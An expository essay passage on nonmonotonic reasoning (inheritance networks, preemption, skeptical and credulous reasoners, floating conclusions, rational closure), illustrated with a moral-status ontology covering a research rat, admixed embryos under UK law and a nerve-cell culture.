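Inheritance networks build specificity into a diagram whose points are individuals, classes and properties. A positive link $A \rightarrow B$ means that $A$s are normally $B$s, and a negative link $A \nrightarrow B$ means that $A$s are normally not $B$s. Many of these systems treat every link between classes as a default, even links that have no exceptions, such as "rats are mammals".

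A path is a chain of links, each starting where the last one ended. *Semantic Inheritance Networks*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paths so that only the last link may be negative. For example, penguins do not fly, and things that fly have wings, but we cannot infer from this whether penguins have wings.

Each path is an argument for a conclusion about whatever stands at its start. In the rat example, with statement 5 as a default, three paths from Pip matter:

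1. $\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{ResearchRat} \rightarrow \text{Rat} \rightarrow \text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{Inspected}$
2. $\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{ResearchRat} \nrightarrow \text{Inspected}$
3. $\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{ResearchRat} \rightarrow \text{Rat} \rightarrow \text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{ProtectedFromCruelty}$

Paths 1 and 2 reach opposite conclusions. The last step of path 1 uses a rule about mammals, while the last step of path 2 uses a rule about research-bred rats. Path 1 passes through *ResearchRat* on its way to *Mammal*, which shows that *ResearchRat* is the more specific class. Path 2 therefore overrides path 1, which researchers call preemption. No path conflicts with path 3, so its conclusion stands. As intended, the program concludes that Pip is not inspected and that she is protected from cruelty.

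If the program has only the fact that Pip is a rat, the path $\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{Rat} \rightarrow \text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{Inspected}$ is unopposed, so the program infers that she is inspected. That conclusion still holds if she is a wild-caught rat.

The result depends on attaching both protections directly to *Mammal*. If a designer had reasoned that inspectors prevent cruelty and drawn $\text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{Inspected} \rightarrow \text{ProtectedFromCruelty}$ instead, Pip's only route to protection from cruelty would run through inspection, and exempting her from inspection would also remove her protection from cruelty. Reiter noticed the same problem in a hierarchy that places birds under flying things and flying things under animals. Because penguins are an exception to flying, one can no longer infer that they are animals. To fix this, he required an unbroken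 chain of exceptionless links wherever a statement has no exceptions. In a moral status ontology, one protection should therefore depend on another only if losing the second ought to mean losing the first.

Networks also limit the damage from bad data. In ordinary logic, one contradictory record about Pip allowed a program to prove anything about monkeys, whereas in a network, a conclusion about monkeys needs a path that starts from monkeys. A fault in one part of a network therefore need not affect the rest, which Touretzky, Horty and Thomason describe as graceful degradation in *A Clash of Intuitions*.

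### A shortcut from Pip to *Mammal*

Early systems, such as the one Scott Fahlman designed in the 1970s, NETL, used a simpler method and took the shortest path. This method is fast and easy to program, and it often agrees with specificity, since a narrow class is usually fewer steps away. In the rat example, the path against inspection has two links and the path for it has four, so the shorter path gives the right answer. Eklund (1994), in *Research developments in multiple inheritance with exceptions*, notes that the method is provably correct for trees, in which everything has at most one parent.

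Now suppose the laboratory imports a veterinary register that lists every animal in the building simply as a mammal. This adds the link $\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{Mammal}$. The link is true, and it is redundant, because Pip was already a mammal by way of *Rat*. But it creates a new path:

$$\text{Pip} \rightarrow \text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{Inspected}$$

This path has two links, the same number as the path against inspection, so a program that looks for the shortest path will either pick an answer arbitrarily or report that Pip both is and is not inspected. The result is worse if the laboratory files Pip under *Colony7*, a group of research-bred rats, instead of directly under *ResearchRat*. The path against inspection then has three links, so the path for inspection is shorter and the program concludes that Pip is inspected, even though nobody has changed a rule or entered anything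 false.

The textbook example is Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are normally grey and royal elephants are not, so Clyde isn't grey. Adding the true but redundant statement that Clyde is an elephant creates two paths of equal length with opposite conclusions. Touretzky and his co-authors used this case to argue that path length is the wrong thing to measure.

Preemption gives the right answer with or without the shortcut from Pip to *Mammal*. *ResearchRat* still lies between them on the longer route, so its rule still overrides the one about mammals. Redundant links are common when people merge databases, so a hierarchy of protections needs a method whose answers don't change when such links are added.

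### Exceptions to exceptions

A subclass can return to the rule that its parent broke. Etherington works through an example from Fahlman's group. Molluscs normally have shells. Cephalopods are molluscs that normally don't. Nautiluses are cephalopods that do. For a nautilus named Nell, there are three paths:

1. $\text{Nell} \rightarrow \text{Nautilus} \rightarrow \text{Shell}$
2. $\text{Nell} \rightarrow \text{Nautilus} \rightarrow \text{Cephalopod} \nrightarrow \text{Shell}$
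3. $\text{Nell} \rightarrow \text{Nautilus} \rightarrow \text{Cephalopod} \rightarrow \text{Mollusc} \rightarrow \text{Shell}$

The rule about nautiluses is the most specific one that applies to Nell, so Nell has a shell. Only the rules about cephalopods and molluscs apply to an octopus, and the cephalopod rule is more specific, so an octopus has no shell. A snail is covered only by the mollusc rule, so it has a shell. Each further level of exceptions needs only one more link.

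Etherington's own version puts the exceptions into the consistency checks. The rule about molluscs has the condition "unless it is a cephalopod", and the rule about cephalopods has the condition "unless it is a nautilus". With both conditions, each animal has a single extension. Without the first, nautiluses are still classified correctly, but a cephalopod not known to be a nautilus gets two extensions, one with a shell and one without. A designer who tested only nautiluses would miss the fault.

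The chain also leaves open whether Nell has a shell because molluscs do, or only because nautiluses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. Mammals normally don't fly, bats do, and baby bats don't yet, but it is unclear whether that makes baby bats ordinary mammals. Touretzky, Thomason and Horty give a case where the more general default is clearly not the reason. A chicken with a jet pack can fly, even though chickens normally can't, but its flying has nothing to do with the fact that birds fly.

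This matters for protections because rules change. With statement 5 as a default, someone can account for the laboratory that invites the inspectors in by adding one link, from research-bred rats in volunteering laboratories to *Inspected*, without changing the other rules. Those rats are then inspected, as mammals normally are, but the reason is the laboratory's invitation. If the government later abolished inspections for mammals in general, the invitation would still stand. If it doubled the number of visits that mammals receive, the volunteers would not obviously have agreed to the extra ones. A person can see which rule the protection depends on if the program displays the winning path, but not if it displays only "inspected".

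### Two networks with the same shape

In the cases so far, the more specific class was easy to find because the overriding class lay on the only route to the wider class, or on a route that a redundant link bypassed. But an individual can also reach the wider class by a second route, through a class unrelated to the exception.

Touretzky and his co-authors compare two networks of this kind. In one, Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. In the other, George is both a chaplain and a marine.

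| | Clyde's network | George's network |
|---|---|---|
| Wider class | Elephant | Man |
| Default for the wider class | Grey | Drinks beer |
| Subclass with the opposite default | Royal elephant | Chaplain |
| Subclass with no default of its own | African elephant | Marine |

Under on-path preemption, a class can override a path only if it lies on the path itself or on a stretch that the path skips by a redundant link. The argument that Clyde is grey follows the path from Clyde to *African elephant* to *elephant* to *grey*. *Royal elephant* is not on that path, and the path has no redundant link that skips over it. *Royal elephant* therefore can't override the argument, and Clyde's colour stays undecided.

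The computer scientist Erik Sandewall objected in 1986 that this is too cautious. In the network, African elephants are grey only because elephants are, and royal elephants are an exception to that rule. Sandewall proposed a more permissive version, off-path preemption, under which a class on *any* path from Clyde to *elephant* can override a rule about elephants. *Royal elephant* is on such a path, so Clyde is not grey, and most people would agree.

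George's network has the same structure, so off-path preemption must treat it the same way and conclude that George doesn't drink beer. Touretzky and his co-authors are much less sure here. Marines and chaplains both differ from the typical man, and perhaps from each other, so it is hard to guess which group George takes after. They would most like to know what proportion of marines drink beer. If it is far higher than the proportion of chaplains who abstain, the better guess is that George drinks.

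In *A Parametric Definition for a Family of Inheritance Reasoners*, Vogel and Popowich report a defence of off-path preemption by Al-Asady and Narayanan, who object that the doubt about George goes against the basic principle of these systems. The only reason in the network to think that George drinks is that he is a man, and specific information should override such general information. This seems right as a claim about what the network contains, but the doubt comes from what readers know about marines, and none of that is in the network.

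Touretzky and his co-authors suggest that if marines are unusually keen drinkers, someone can add a direct link from *marine* to *drinks beer*. The link is redundant for marines in general, who already inherit beer drinking from men, but it provides a second reason to conclude that George drinks beer, one that doesn't depend on his being a man. His two subclasses then conflict directly. Neither contains the other, so specificity cannot resolve the conflict, and George is in the same position as Nixon, the Quaker Republican.

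*Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization* (Sandewall, 2010) describes a later system in which being a royal elephant cancels the inference from *elephant* to *grey* without implying that Clyde is some other colour. Whether Clyde should still inherit *grey* from a second class depends on how that class relates to royal elephants. If the two classes have nearly the same members, the second class is no evidence that he is grey, and the network should record the exception for it too. If the classes are unrelated with respect to colour, and most members of the second class really are grey, the inference is reasonable. Sandewall argues more generally that no method of inference can make up for a model that leaves out significant information about exceptions.

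The same thing can happen to Pip. Suppose the laboratory also records her as an albino mammal. This gives her a second route to *Mammal*, and so to inspection, that bypasses *ResearchRat*. Her colour has nothing to do with inspections, so the exemption should still apply. If the record instead lists her as an exhibited mammal, because the laboratory shows her to visiting schools, the network has the same shape, but public display could well be a separate reason to inspect an animal.

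On-path preemption leaves both cases undecided, so recording an animal's colour could stop the program from answering. Off-path preemption exempts Pip in both, and would do so without flagging the second case for review. Neither method can tell the two cases apart, because both look only at links. Touretzky and his co-authors chose the off-path version for their own cautious reasoner because it allows more conclusions, and Schlechta (2007), in *An Analysis of Defeasible Inheritance Systems*, also arrives at it. But the 1980s comparison concludes that there may be no single best approach. Two competent programmers could therefore load the same classes and rules into a hierarchy of moral status and get different answers about whether an animal is protected.

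The missing information is also different when the rule is about protection. A survey of marines could settle the question about George, but a survey of exhibited mammals would show only how often inspectors visit them, not whether being on display is a reason to visit. Eklund describes a long-running disagreement over whether "normally" refers to a proportion or to a convention that people follow when they have no other information. The rules in a moral status ontology are closer to conventions. Somebody has to decide whether a class provides a reason of its own and record that decision.

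The natural way to record it is a direct link from *ExhibitedMammal* to *Inspected*. Like the link from marines to beer, it looks redundant, because exhibited mammals already inherit inspection from *Mammal*. Eklund points out that a redundant link may be a by-product of the existing network or may represent independently verified information, and that only the second kind should affect the conclusions. The veterinary register's link from Pip to *Mammal* added no information, so deleting it would do no harm. Deleting the link from *ExhibitedMammal* to *Inspected* in the same clean-up would erase the only record that being on display matters. A program using off-path preemption would then exempt Pip, whereas keeping the link leaves her case as an open conflict that a person can review.

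## What should follow when two inherited verdicts conflict?

Specificity settles Pip's case, but not that of Nixon, the Quaker Republican. Logicians call his case the Nixon diamond:

$$\text{Nixon} \rightarrow \text{Quaker} \rightarrow \text{Pacifist} \qquad\quad \text{Nixon} \rightarrow \text{Republican} \nrightarrow \text{Pacifist}$$

Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, so a person who is both inherits conflicting verdicts. Many Quakers are not Republicans and most Republicans are not Quakers, so neither rule is more specific than the other and preemption can't resolve the conflict. Counting links doesn't help either, since both paths from the person to a verdict have two.

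### Skeptical and credulous reasoners

A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion where the arguments conflict. It concludes that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and leaves open whether he is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner builds one set of conclusions in which he is a pacifist and another in which he isn't. These are the two extensions that Reiter's default logic gives for the same facts.

Someone who uses a credulous program still has to decide what to believe. The program could pick one extension arbitrarily, as people often do with conflicting information, but Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, points out that different reasoners could then pick different extensions. Two copies of the same program might give different verdicts on the same animal. Alternatively, the program could accept every statement that appears in at least one extension. It would then accept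 both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", but not their conjunction, because no single extension contains both. Horty notes that this oddity disappears if the program reports only that there is good reason to believe each statement. The user would still have to decide which one to believe.

Extensions preserve some information that a skeptical reasoner discards. Stein (1991), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance Hierarchies*, gives the example of the platypus, which has fur like a mammal but lays eggs. A program with one default for each feature can't settle whether platypuses are mammals, but it can conclude that if they are, they produce milk. A conditional answer like this would let laboratory staff see what depends on a dispute about a being's status while the dispute continues.

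A credulous reasoner can also treat like cases differently. In *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, Schlechta and Makinson (1992) observe that many definitions allow a single extension to settle a conflict one way for one individual and the opposite way for another of the same class. Richmond Thomason called this capriciousness. If two embryos from the same dish have identical records, the same extension could require a licence for the first but not the second, which would be logically consistent but hard to defend as a policy.

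### An embryo with human and animal DNA

Suppose a hierarchy contains two defaults about research on embryos, where "animal" means an animal other than a human:

1. Embryos with human DNA normally need a licence.
2. Embryos with animal DNA normally do not need a licence.

A researcher puts the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg. The resulting embryo has human DNA in its nucleus and cow DNA in its mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. It falls under both defaults, and neither class contains the other. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether the researcher needs a licence, and a credulous one returns two extensions, one in which a licence is required and one in which it isn't. The researcher still has to either apply for a licence or start work without one.

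UK law avoids this conflict by creating another class. Section 1 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines "embryo" as a live human embryo and excludes human admixed embryos. Section 4A defines human admixed embryos and gives them their own rules. Nobody may create, keep or use one without a licence. No licence can allow anyone to keep one for more than 14 days, not counting time in storage, or after the primitive streak (an early sign that the embryo's cells are separating into distinct types) appears, if that is sooner. Nobody may place one in a woman, and no licence can authorise placing one in an animal.

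Most of the definition depends on how someone made the embryo. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), which added section 4A, describe four kinds of this sort:

- embryos made from human cells and animal eggs by cloning techniques, like the one with the cow's egg;
- hybrids of a human egg and animal sperm, or the reverse;
- human embryos with added animal DNA;
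- human embryos with added animal cells, where a single cell is enough.

The amount of animal DNA matters only for a catch-all category, which covers any other embryo containing both human and animal DNA "in which the animal DNA is not predominant".

That test would decide the case of a mouse embryo to which a researcher adds human cells. The embryo was never human, and nobody made it by cloning or by mixing eggs and sperm, so none of the four descriptions fits. If mouse DNA predominates, the embryo is outside the class and needs no licence under section 4A. Otherwise it is in the class, even if there is an exact tie, because the animal DNA is not predominant.

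In terms of an inheritance network, Parliament added a class below both *embryos with human DNA* and *embryos with animal DNA*, and linked it directly to a licence. Specificity can now settle the cases that fall in the new class. The residual test also uses a quantity, which the original hierarchy could not express because a link records only that an embryo has human DNA, not how much. None of this followed from the two defaults, so Parliament had to decide which mixtures to regulate. Ministers can amend the definitions by regulations if developments in science or medicine call for it.

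A programmer encoding the statute would have to decide what "predominant" means and when to measure it, because Section 4A specifies neither and the proportions could change as the cells divide. Not every rule in the statute clearly protects the embryo. The licence restricts what researchers may do to it, but the 14-day limit stops them from keeping it alive, which doesn't benefit the embryo if it has any interests.

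### When one dispute feeds another

A conflict can also occur partway along a path. Touretzky and colleagues extend the Nixon diamond by adding that pacifists are normally anti-military, that football fans normally are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. Whether he is anti-military then depends partly on whether he is a pacifist, which is unsettled. They call cases like this cascaded ambiguities.

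The same thing could happen to a culture of nerve cells in a laboratory. Suppose the hierarchy contains four defaults, the first two of which stand in for a scientific dispute:

1. Cultures with organised electrical activity are normally sentient.
2. Cultures without sense organs are normally not sentient.
3. Nobody may normally discard a sentient thing.
4. Staff may normally discard laboratory cultures.

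The culture has organised electrical activity but no sense organs. A reasoner that blocks ambiguity finds conflicting arguments about sentience and accepts neither answer. Statement 3 applies only if the culture is accepted as *sentient*, so statement 4 is unopposed and the program concludes that disposal is permitted. A reasoner that propagates ambiguity lets an unsettled argument keep opposing others. Because the culture might be sentient, statement 3 might forbid disposal, so the program reaches no conclusion about disposal either.

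Under blocking, giving statement 3 priority over statement 4 wouldn't protect the culture, because a rule that never applies can't override anything. Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* gives a parallel case about Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. By default, people in Chicago have guns and pacifists don't, and the rule about pacifists is the stronger one. A blocking reasoner still concludes that Dixon has a gun, because it drops the argument about pacifism at the first conflict. Makinson and Schlechta call such arguments zombies, because they are too weak to accept but can still affect other arguments.

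The case for blocking is that an argument that relies on a disputed claim is weaker than one that doesn't. Billington's *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) sets out a puzzle with the same structure as the culture case. If we knew that the culture was sentient, the evidence for and against disposal would be equal. We don't know that, so the evidence against is weaker, and the best bet is that disposal is allowed. Blocking also keeps a dispute from spreading through the hierarchy and leaving dozens of practical questions unanswered. Most forms of defeasible logic use blocking, according to *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011).

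This argument assumes that the evidence for disposal is independent of the dispute, which may not be true in a hierarchy of moral status. Staff may discard laboratory cultures presumably because ordinary cultures cannot be harmed. If so, any doubt about whether this culture is sentient is also a doubt about whether statement 4 should cover it. Blocking counts that doubt against protecting the culture but not against discarding it.

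Propagation has the advantage of never drawing a conclusion that some extension would reverse. With no priority between statements 3 and 4, the culture has three extensions. In one it is sentient and nobody may discard it. In another it is sentient but staff may discard it, because statement 4 prevails over statement 3. In the third it is not sentient and staff may discard it. Disposal is allowed in two of the three, but that doesn't make it two-thirds likely to be acceptable, since the count depends only on how somebody wrote the rules. Schlechta and Makinson object that under blocking, skepticism about part of a diagram turns into credulity about the whole.

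Propagation can take a lot of computation. Each independent conflict can double the number of extensions, so 20 conflicts can produce more than a million. Schlechta and Makinson report that finding the conclusions common to all extensions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also report that, under weak assumptions, no method can always find these conclusions by working directly along the paths with a fixed number of labels, such as "valid", "invalid" and "invalid but still destructive".

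### Choosing a standard for each rule

Billington compares the two policies to standards of proof in English and American law. Blocking corresponds to the balance of probabilities, which courts use in civil cases, and propagation to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which they use in criminal cases. He recommends blocking when the benefit of being right outweighs the penalty for being wrong, and propagation when the penalty is greater. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* likewise suggests that propagation may be preferable where an incorrect conclusion would do serious harm. Following this advice, a program could use blocking to decide which shelf a culture goes on and propagation to decide whether staff may destroy it.

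Sometimes a single question needs both ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagation. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) imagine a trial in which two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant was responsible. The law presumes that defendants are not guilty and compensates people found innocent after a wrongful accusation. If the program blocks ambiguity throughout, it finds the defendant not guilty and awards compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence of responsibility. If it propagates ambiguity throughout, it can't decide about compensation. Governatori and Maher instead write a standard into each rule. The compensation rule applies only if "not guilty" can be proved under propagation, but the program decides compensation itself under blocking, so this defendant gets none.

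The same design suits the nerve-cell culture. The general default would be that nobody may discard a culture, and a stronger rule would allow disposal if "not sentient" can be proved under propagation. Staff could discard a yeast culture, provided that the hierarchy has a default that yeast is not sentient and no opposing rule. "Not sentient" can't be proved for the nerve-cell culture, so the program concludes that staff must keep it. This is more useful than reaching no conclusion, because staff will have to either keep or discard the culture anyway. If the disposal software stops them only when it can prove a prohibition, "no conclusion" has the same effect as permission.

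### Agreement on the result but not on the reason

Conflicting arguments sometimes lead to the same place. Imagine a country with one set of rules for human embryos and another for animal embryos, where no embryo can fall under both. Embryos with human DNA normally fall under the human regime, and embryos with animal DNA normally fall under the animal regime. Each regime requires a licence for research. An embryo with both kinds of DNA has two extensions:

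$$\Phi_1: \text{HumanDNA} \rightarrow \text{HumanRegime} \rightarrow \text{Licence}$$
$$\Phi_2: \text{AnimalDNA} \rightarrow \text{AnimalRegime} \rightarrow \text{Licence}$$

"This embryo needs a licence" is a floating conclusion, meaning that every extension supports it, but by a different path. Whether a skeptical reasoner should accept it depends on what the reasoner looks for in common. If $C(\Phi)$ stands for the conclusions that a set of arguments supports, the choice is between:

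$$C(\Phi_1 \cap \Phi_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(\Phi_1) \cap C(\Phi_2)$$

Under the left-hand formula, the program keeps only the arguments that the extensions share and then draws their conclusions. The two extensions share no argument for a licence, so the program doesn't require one. Under the right-hand formula, the program draws each extension's conclusions first and keeps those that match, so it requires a licence because both extensions conclude that one is needed.

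Makinson and Schlechta argued in 1991 for comparing conclusions rather than arguments. Every way of settling the conflict leaves some argument for the licence, and they thought it an oversimplification to require the same argument each time. A method that keeps only one set of accepted arguments cannot reach such floating conclusions without arbitrarily favouring one side, so they considered these conclusions a deep difficulty for the skeptical theory of Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. Mao and Zhou disagree in *The Cause and Treatments of Floating Conclusions and Zombie Paths*, and propose a small revision to that theory's definition of a permitted path.

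Horty replied that the conclusions themselves are suspect. In his example, a son wants to buy a yacht and must put down a large deposit now, which he will lose unless he inherits at least half a million dollars. His parents have half a million each, and both will certainly die within a month. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother, but their mother is leaving hers to the son. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, but their father is leaving his to the son. Both siblings are extremely reliable, and on either account the son can afford the yacht.

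But the letters contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Each might also be half right, with the father's money going to the brother and the mother's to the sister, which would leave the son with nothing. Most people who heard the example from Horty distrusted the conclusion that the son will inherit. For anyone who doesn't, Horty compares the son's confidence before and after he reads the sister's letter. With only the brother's letter, it would be reasonable to pay the deposit. The sister also writes that the son will get half a million, yet it seems legitimate for him to be less confident after reading her letter. If so, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by the same argument in every extension.

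Prakken accepts that some floating conclusions are bad but attributes this to missing information. A contradiction between two witnesses is normally a reason to trust neither, and a designer can add this as a further default. Then, if one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and the other says the suspect shot the victim, their testimony no longer establishes a killing. Other conflicts don't discredit their sources. For example, Brygt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Either way, he probably likes ice skating. Prakken also sees no need for a judge to choose between two readings of a legal norm if both lead to the same verdict.

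Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, turn this into a default. A reasoner should accept a floating conclusion unless the conflict discredits the sources or some plausible position between the two sides doesn't support the conclusion. They compare two women who each work in one city and have a spouse living in another. Mary's cities are Toronto and Vancouver, so she probably lives in one or the other. Carol's are College Park and Alexandria, on either side of Washington, and she may well live in between. The two cases have the same logical form, so a program needs facts about distance to tell them apart.

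Applied to the embryo, this default favours the licence at first sight, because a dispute about which regime applies does not discredit either regime. But the embryo might fall under neither, just as the son might inherit from neither parent. The UK statute shows how this could happen. Its definition of "embryo" excludes human admixed embryos, so a licence rule attached only to that word would not have reached them, and section 4A had to impose the requirement separately. A designer can close the gap with a strict statement that every embryo falls under one regime or the other. If the licence rules are strict too, the licence then follows by ordinary logic, where $H$ and $A$ stand for the two regimes and $L$ for the licence:

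$$H \vee A,\quad H \rightarrow L,\quad A \rightarrow L \;\vdash\; L$$

This argument holds in both extensions, so the program no longer depends on either disputed default. Determining whether $H \vee A$ is true requires reading the law.

Protection can reasonably rest on agreement of this kind, but its details will be missing. The program can conclude that the embryo needs a licence without being able to determine which authority should issue it or on what terms. Moral theories can likewise agree on a protection but not on the reason for it. Suppose one theory forbids cruelty to Pip for her own sake, while Kant's forbids it only for the sake of other humans. "Pip is protected from cruelty" is then a floating conclusion, since both theories support it, but "Pip has moral status" is not. If an automated device hurts her and no human will ever know, the two theories may no longer both support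 even the protection. A hierarchy should therefore store both arguments with the shared conclusion, so that someone can check whether it still holds when circumstances change.

Legal systems differ on whether it is enough that both possibilities lead to the same result. Schuster and colleagues describe a man caught with stolen jewellery who claims he bought it. Theft and buying stolen goods are both crimes in Germany and the Netherlands. German law allows a court to convict him of the less serious offence, since he committed one of the two. Dutch law requires evidence of which one. But a mistaken conviction punishes an innocent man, while a mistaken licence requirement gives a researcher some extra paperwork. Someone could therefore consistently prefer the Dutch rule for convictions and still accept floating conclusions about protection.

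### Settling conflicts in favour of protection

Horty considers a version of the yacht example in which the deposit is one dollar. Many people would then pay it, even on the strength of a floating conclusion. If the acceptable amount of support depends on the cost of a mistake, the same should hold for the nerve-cell culture. Let $p$ be the probability that it is sentient, $D$ the harm of discarding it if it is, and $K$ the cost of keeping it if it isn't. Keeping it has the lower expected cost when

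$$pD > (1-p)K, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{K}{K+D}$$

If wrongful disposal is 99 times as bad as needless storage, staff should keep the culture whenever the probability of sentience is above 1%. A hierarchy of defaults contains none of these numbers, but it can include a rule that also favors protection, under which a protection applies if at least one extension supports it and a permission applies only if every extension does.

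Under this rule the embryo with the cow's egg needs a licence and the nerve-cell culture stays in its incubator. The rabbit on the meat farm must be inspected, since one default requires inspection and another exempts it. Pip is still not inspected, because specificity has already defeated the argument for inspecting her and left only one extension, which doesn't include an inspection.

The rule also makes protection very easy to obtain. Defaults in these networks carry no weights, so a poor argument counts as much as a good one unless something more specific defeats it. If somebody adds "things with electrical activity are normally sentient", pocket calculators are protected until somebody writes an exception. Each needless protection does some harm, often to another being. For example, a patient might be waiting for a treatment that uses up the culture.

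Leaning towards protection gives no direction when each option would harm a protected being. Suppose the culture will die without a serum, and the laboratory can obtain the serum only by a procedure that would be cruel to Pip. Some extensions forbid staff to let the culture die, and every extension forbids cruelty to Pip. Under the rule, both prohibitions hold, but staff cannot obey both. Horty found the same problem with accepting whatever appears in some extension, but here the clash is between two duties instead of two descriptions of Nixon.

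The program could rank protections by how firmly the hierarchy supports them. Horty suggests that if the consequences of error matter, logics of this kind may need to sort conclusions into several grades of support instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Pip's protection would then come first, because it holds in every extension, while the culture's holds only in some. That seems right for a severe procedure. But the ranking would be the same if the procedure caused Pip a moment's pain and the culture, supposing it is sentient, faced months of suffering as it died. The links record how firmly each protection is supported, but not how much harm is at stake. The program should therefore pass such a case to a person, along with both arguments and any option that avoids the choice. If the culture survives freezing, for example, staff can store it without the serum and leave Pip alone while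 they look for better evidence.

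## What do description logics with defaults add, and what do they lose?

Inheritance networks give the right answers about Pip, but they can express very little. A link joins one class to another, so a network cannot state a rule about animals that are rats or mice, or about any mammal whose keeper holds a licence. Description logics have "and", "or" and "not", as well as relations between individuals. Researchers have worked on adding defaults to them since the early 1990s. The best-known result, rational closure, is logically better behaved than the networks, but under it we can no longer conclude that Pip is protected from cruelty. Several later methods restore that conclusion, with different drawbacks.

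### What "normally" means in a description logic

OWL's semantics describes a situation by which individuals belong to which classes and how they are related. It doesn't mark any mammal as more normal than another, so the word "normally" would have no meaning. OWL is also monotonic, so a program could never withdraw a default conclusion when it learns of an exception.

Bonatti, Faella and colleagues (2017) report in *A New Semantics for Overriding in Description Logics* that people who work on biomedical ontologies want defaults so much that they imitate them with extra classes and strict links, even though the number of extra classes may grow exponentially, as the number of parent classes for ten protections did.

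The usual way to add real defaults is to order individuals by how normal they are. Each individual has a height, which is 0 for the most normal and larger for the more exceptional. A defeasible inclusion, "members of $C$ are normally $D$", is true if the lowest members of $C$ all belong to $D$:

$$C \mathrel{\underset{\sim}{\sqsubset}} D \quad \text{holds if} \quad \min\nolimits_{\prec}(C) \subseteq D$$

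Here $x \prec y$ means $x$ is more normal than $y$, and $\min_{\prec}(C)$ is the set of most normal members of $C$. The other members of $C$ may or may not belong to $D$. Giordano and Gliozzi (2018), in *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies*, write the same condition as $\mathbf{T}(C) \sqsubseteq D$, where $\mathbf{T}(C)$ is the class of typical members of $C$.

Both statements about inspection can be true in one ordering without any class having to be empty. The ordering could place an inspected monkey at height 0 and Pip, who is not inspected, at height 1. The monkey is then the most normal mammal, so mammals are normally inspected. Pip is the most normal research-bred rat, so research-bred rats are normally not inspected.

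Very little follows if a conclusion has to hold in every ordering that fits the statements. For example, "rats are normally inspected" doesn't follow from "mammals are normally inspected", because in some orderings every rat is an exceptional mammal and isn't inspected. Reasoning over all the orderings is also still monotonic. Rational closure instead uses the ordering in which every individual is as typical as the statements allow. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) calls this the presumption of typicality. Robins count as typical birds unless something shows otherwise, so they normally have wings.

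### The rational closure algorithm

Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor defined rational closure in 1992 for propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no relations. Casini and Straccia (2013), in *Defeasible Inheritance-Based Description Logics*, describe a procedure for it that needs only an ordinary reasoner:

1. Treat every default as if it were strict, and check whether each class could still have members. A class that couldn't is exceptional.
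2. Give rank 0 to the classes that pass and to the defaults about them. Set those defaults aside and repeat the test with the rest. The classes that pass this time have rank 1, and so on.
3. To answer a question about a class, use the strict links and only those defaults whose rank is at least as high as the class's own.

If statement 5 in the rat example is a default, the first round uses all three defaults. Mammals and rats can have members, so they have rank 0, as do the defaults about inspecting mammals and protecting them from cruelty. Research-bred rats would have to be both inspected and not inspected, so they are exceptional. The second round uses only the default about research-bred rats, which creates no contradiction on its own, so research-bred rats and that default have rank 1.

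All three defaults apply to rats in general, so rats are normally inspected. Only the default of rank 1 applies to research-bred rats, so they are normally not inspected. The more specific rule therefore takes precedence without any comparison of paths. If research-bred rats in volunteering laboratories are normally inspected, that class gets rank 2 and its own default applies.

The same test can reveal mistakes. If somebody enters both "mammals are normally inspected" and "mammals are normally not inspected", mammals fail every round and the algorithm gives them an infinite rank, which means no situation satisfying the statements contains mammals.

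Rational closure also covers combinations that nobody put in the ontology. It yields the conclusion that brown rats are normally inspected, even if no rule mentions colour. It also satisfies several general principles of reasoning. One is cautious monotony, which means that recording a conclusion already drawn by default never cancels the others. If research-bred rats are normally caged and normally not inspected, then caged research-bred rats are normally not inspected. Casini and Straccia note that the classical inheritance networks violate this principle. Another principle allows reasoning by cases. If embryos under the human regime normally need a licence, and so do embryos under the animal regime, then embryos under one or the other normally need one.

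### The rat in the corridor again

Rational closure brings back an inference that Reiter's defaults avoided. Suppose the program's only information about the animal loose in the corridor is that she is a rat. It infers that she is inspected and, since research-bred rats normally aren't, that she was not bred for research. Making statement 5 a default prevented this in Reiter's logic but doesn't in rational closure, because research-bred rats have a higher rank than rats, and the program treats each rat as being as normal as its record allows.

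Some related logics keep the number of exceptional individuals as small as possible. Bonatti and colleagues point out that this can shrink an exceptional class to its recorded members. If Pip were the only research-bred rat on file, a program using such a logic would infer that no others exist.

A designer could correct the mistake about the corridor rat by adding the true default that rats in this laboratory are normally bred for research. Laboratory rats then fail the first round too, because they would have to be research-bred, and so both inspected and not inspected. They get rank 1, and the program concludes that the corridor rat was probably bred for research and is not inspected. But the rat also loses her protection from cruelty, for the same reason Pip does.

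### Drowning

The program reaches no conclusion about whether research-bred rats are normally protected from cruelty. The default about cruelty has rank 0, so step 3 discards it along with the default about inspection, and nothing else in the hierarchy concerns cruelty. An inheritance network supports the conclusion that Pip is protected from cruelty, but in rational closure one unrelated exception blocks it.

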